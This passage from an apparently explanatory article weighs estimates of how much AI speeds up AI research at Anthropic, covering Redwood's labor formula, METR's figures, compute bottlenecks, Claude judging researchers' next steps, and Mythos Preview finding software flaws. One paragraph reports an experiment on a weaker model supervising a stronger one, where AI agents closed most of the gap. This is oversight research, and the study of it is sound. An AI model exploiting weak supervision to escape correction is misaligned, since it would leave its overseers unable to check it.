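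METR's estimate is considerably higher than 1.33. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Redwood's formula, that would require a serial labor acceleration of about 4.2, close to the figure Redwood had thought very unlikely in April. Redwood's argument may still have been right at the time, since Anthropic's models improved a lot between April and October. But Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the formula, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would require an acceleration of only about 2.

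The comparison is also relevant to computing power, the slow input that people most often expect to hold these companies back. Redwood's formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and computing power at 1, so there is no limit to how much faster work can speed up progress. If σ were 0.5, even infinitely fast staff could make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast, because a fixed supply of computing power would limit their experiments. At a σ of 0.3, the limit would be about 1.3 times. METR's central estimate matches or exceeds both limits, while its lowest estimates are consistent with either value of σ. A severe computing bottleneck is therefore hard to reconcile with the central estimate, unless AI also helps staff get more out of each experiment. Benjamin Jones's research model makes a similar distinction between making machines better at their present tasks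 and giving them new ones.

Computing power is also a slow input that money can expand. Kwa estimates that it is tripling every year, whereas few organizations can buy three times as many sign-offs. In Redwood's formula, the growth in computing power alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even if staff got no more help from AI.

Human decisions may be a longer-lasting limit. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose a next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the proposals. It rated those from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from its best model in April 2026 better 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models'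 proposals better only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Anthropic tested how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. A group of AI agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents could also try many ideas without waiting for anyone's opinion because the scoring was automatic, and most research questions can't be scored that way.

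Anthropic could settle some of this without revealing how it trains its models. The share of time that researchers now spend coding would narrow the range of possible values for σ in Kwa's table. The company could measure how wordy AI's code is by having a model strip every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then comparing how much each shrinks. Records of how long finished experiment code waits for computing power would show whether that wait has grown.

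Faster work inside a laboratory can also create bottlenecks elsewhere. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reports that the limit on cyber defense has moved from finding flaws to fixing them, which is largely up to the people who maintain that software.
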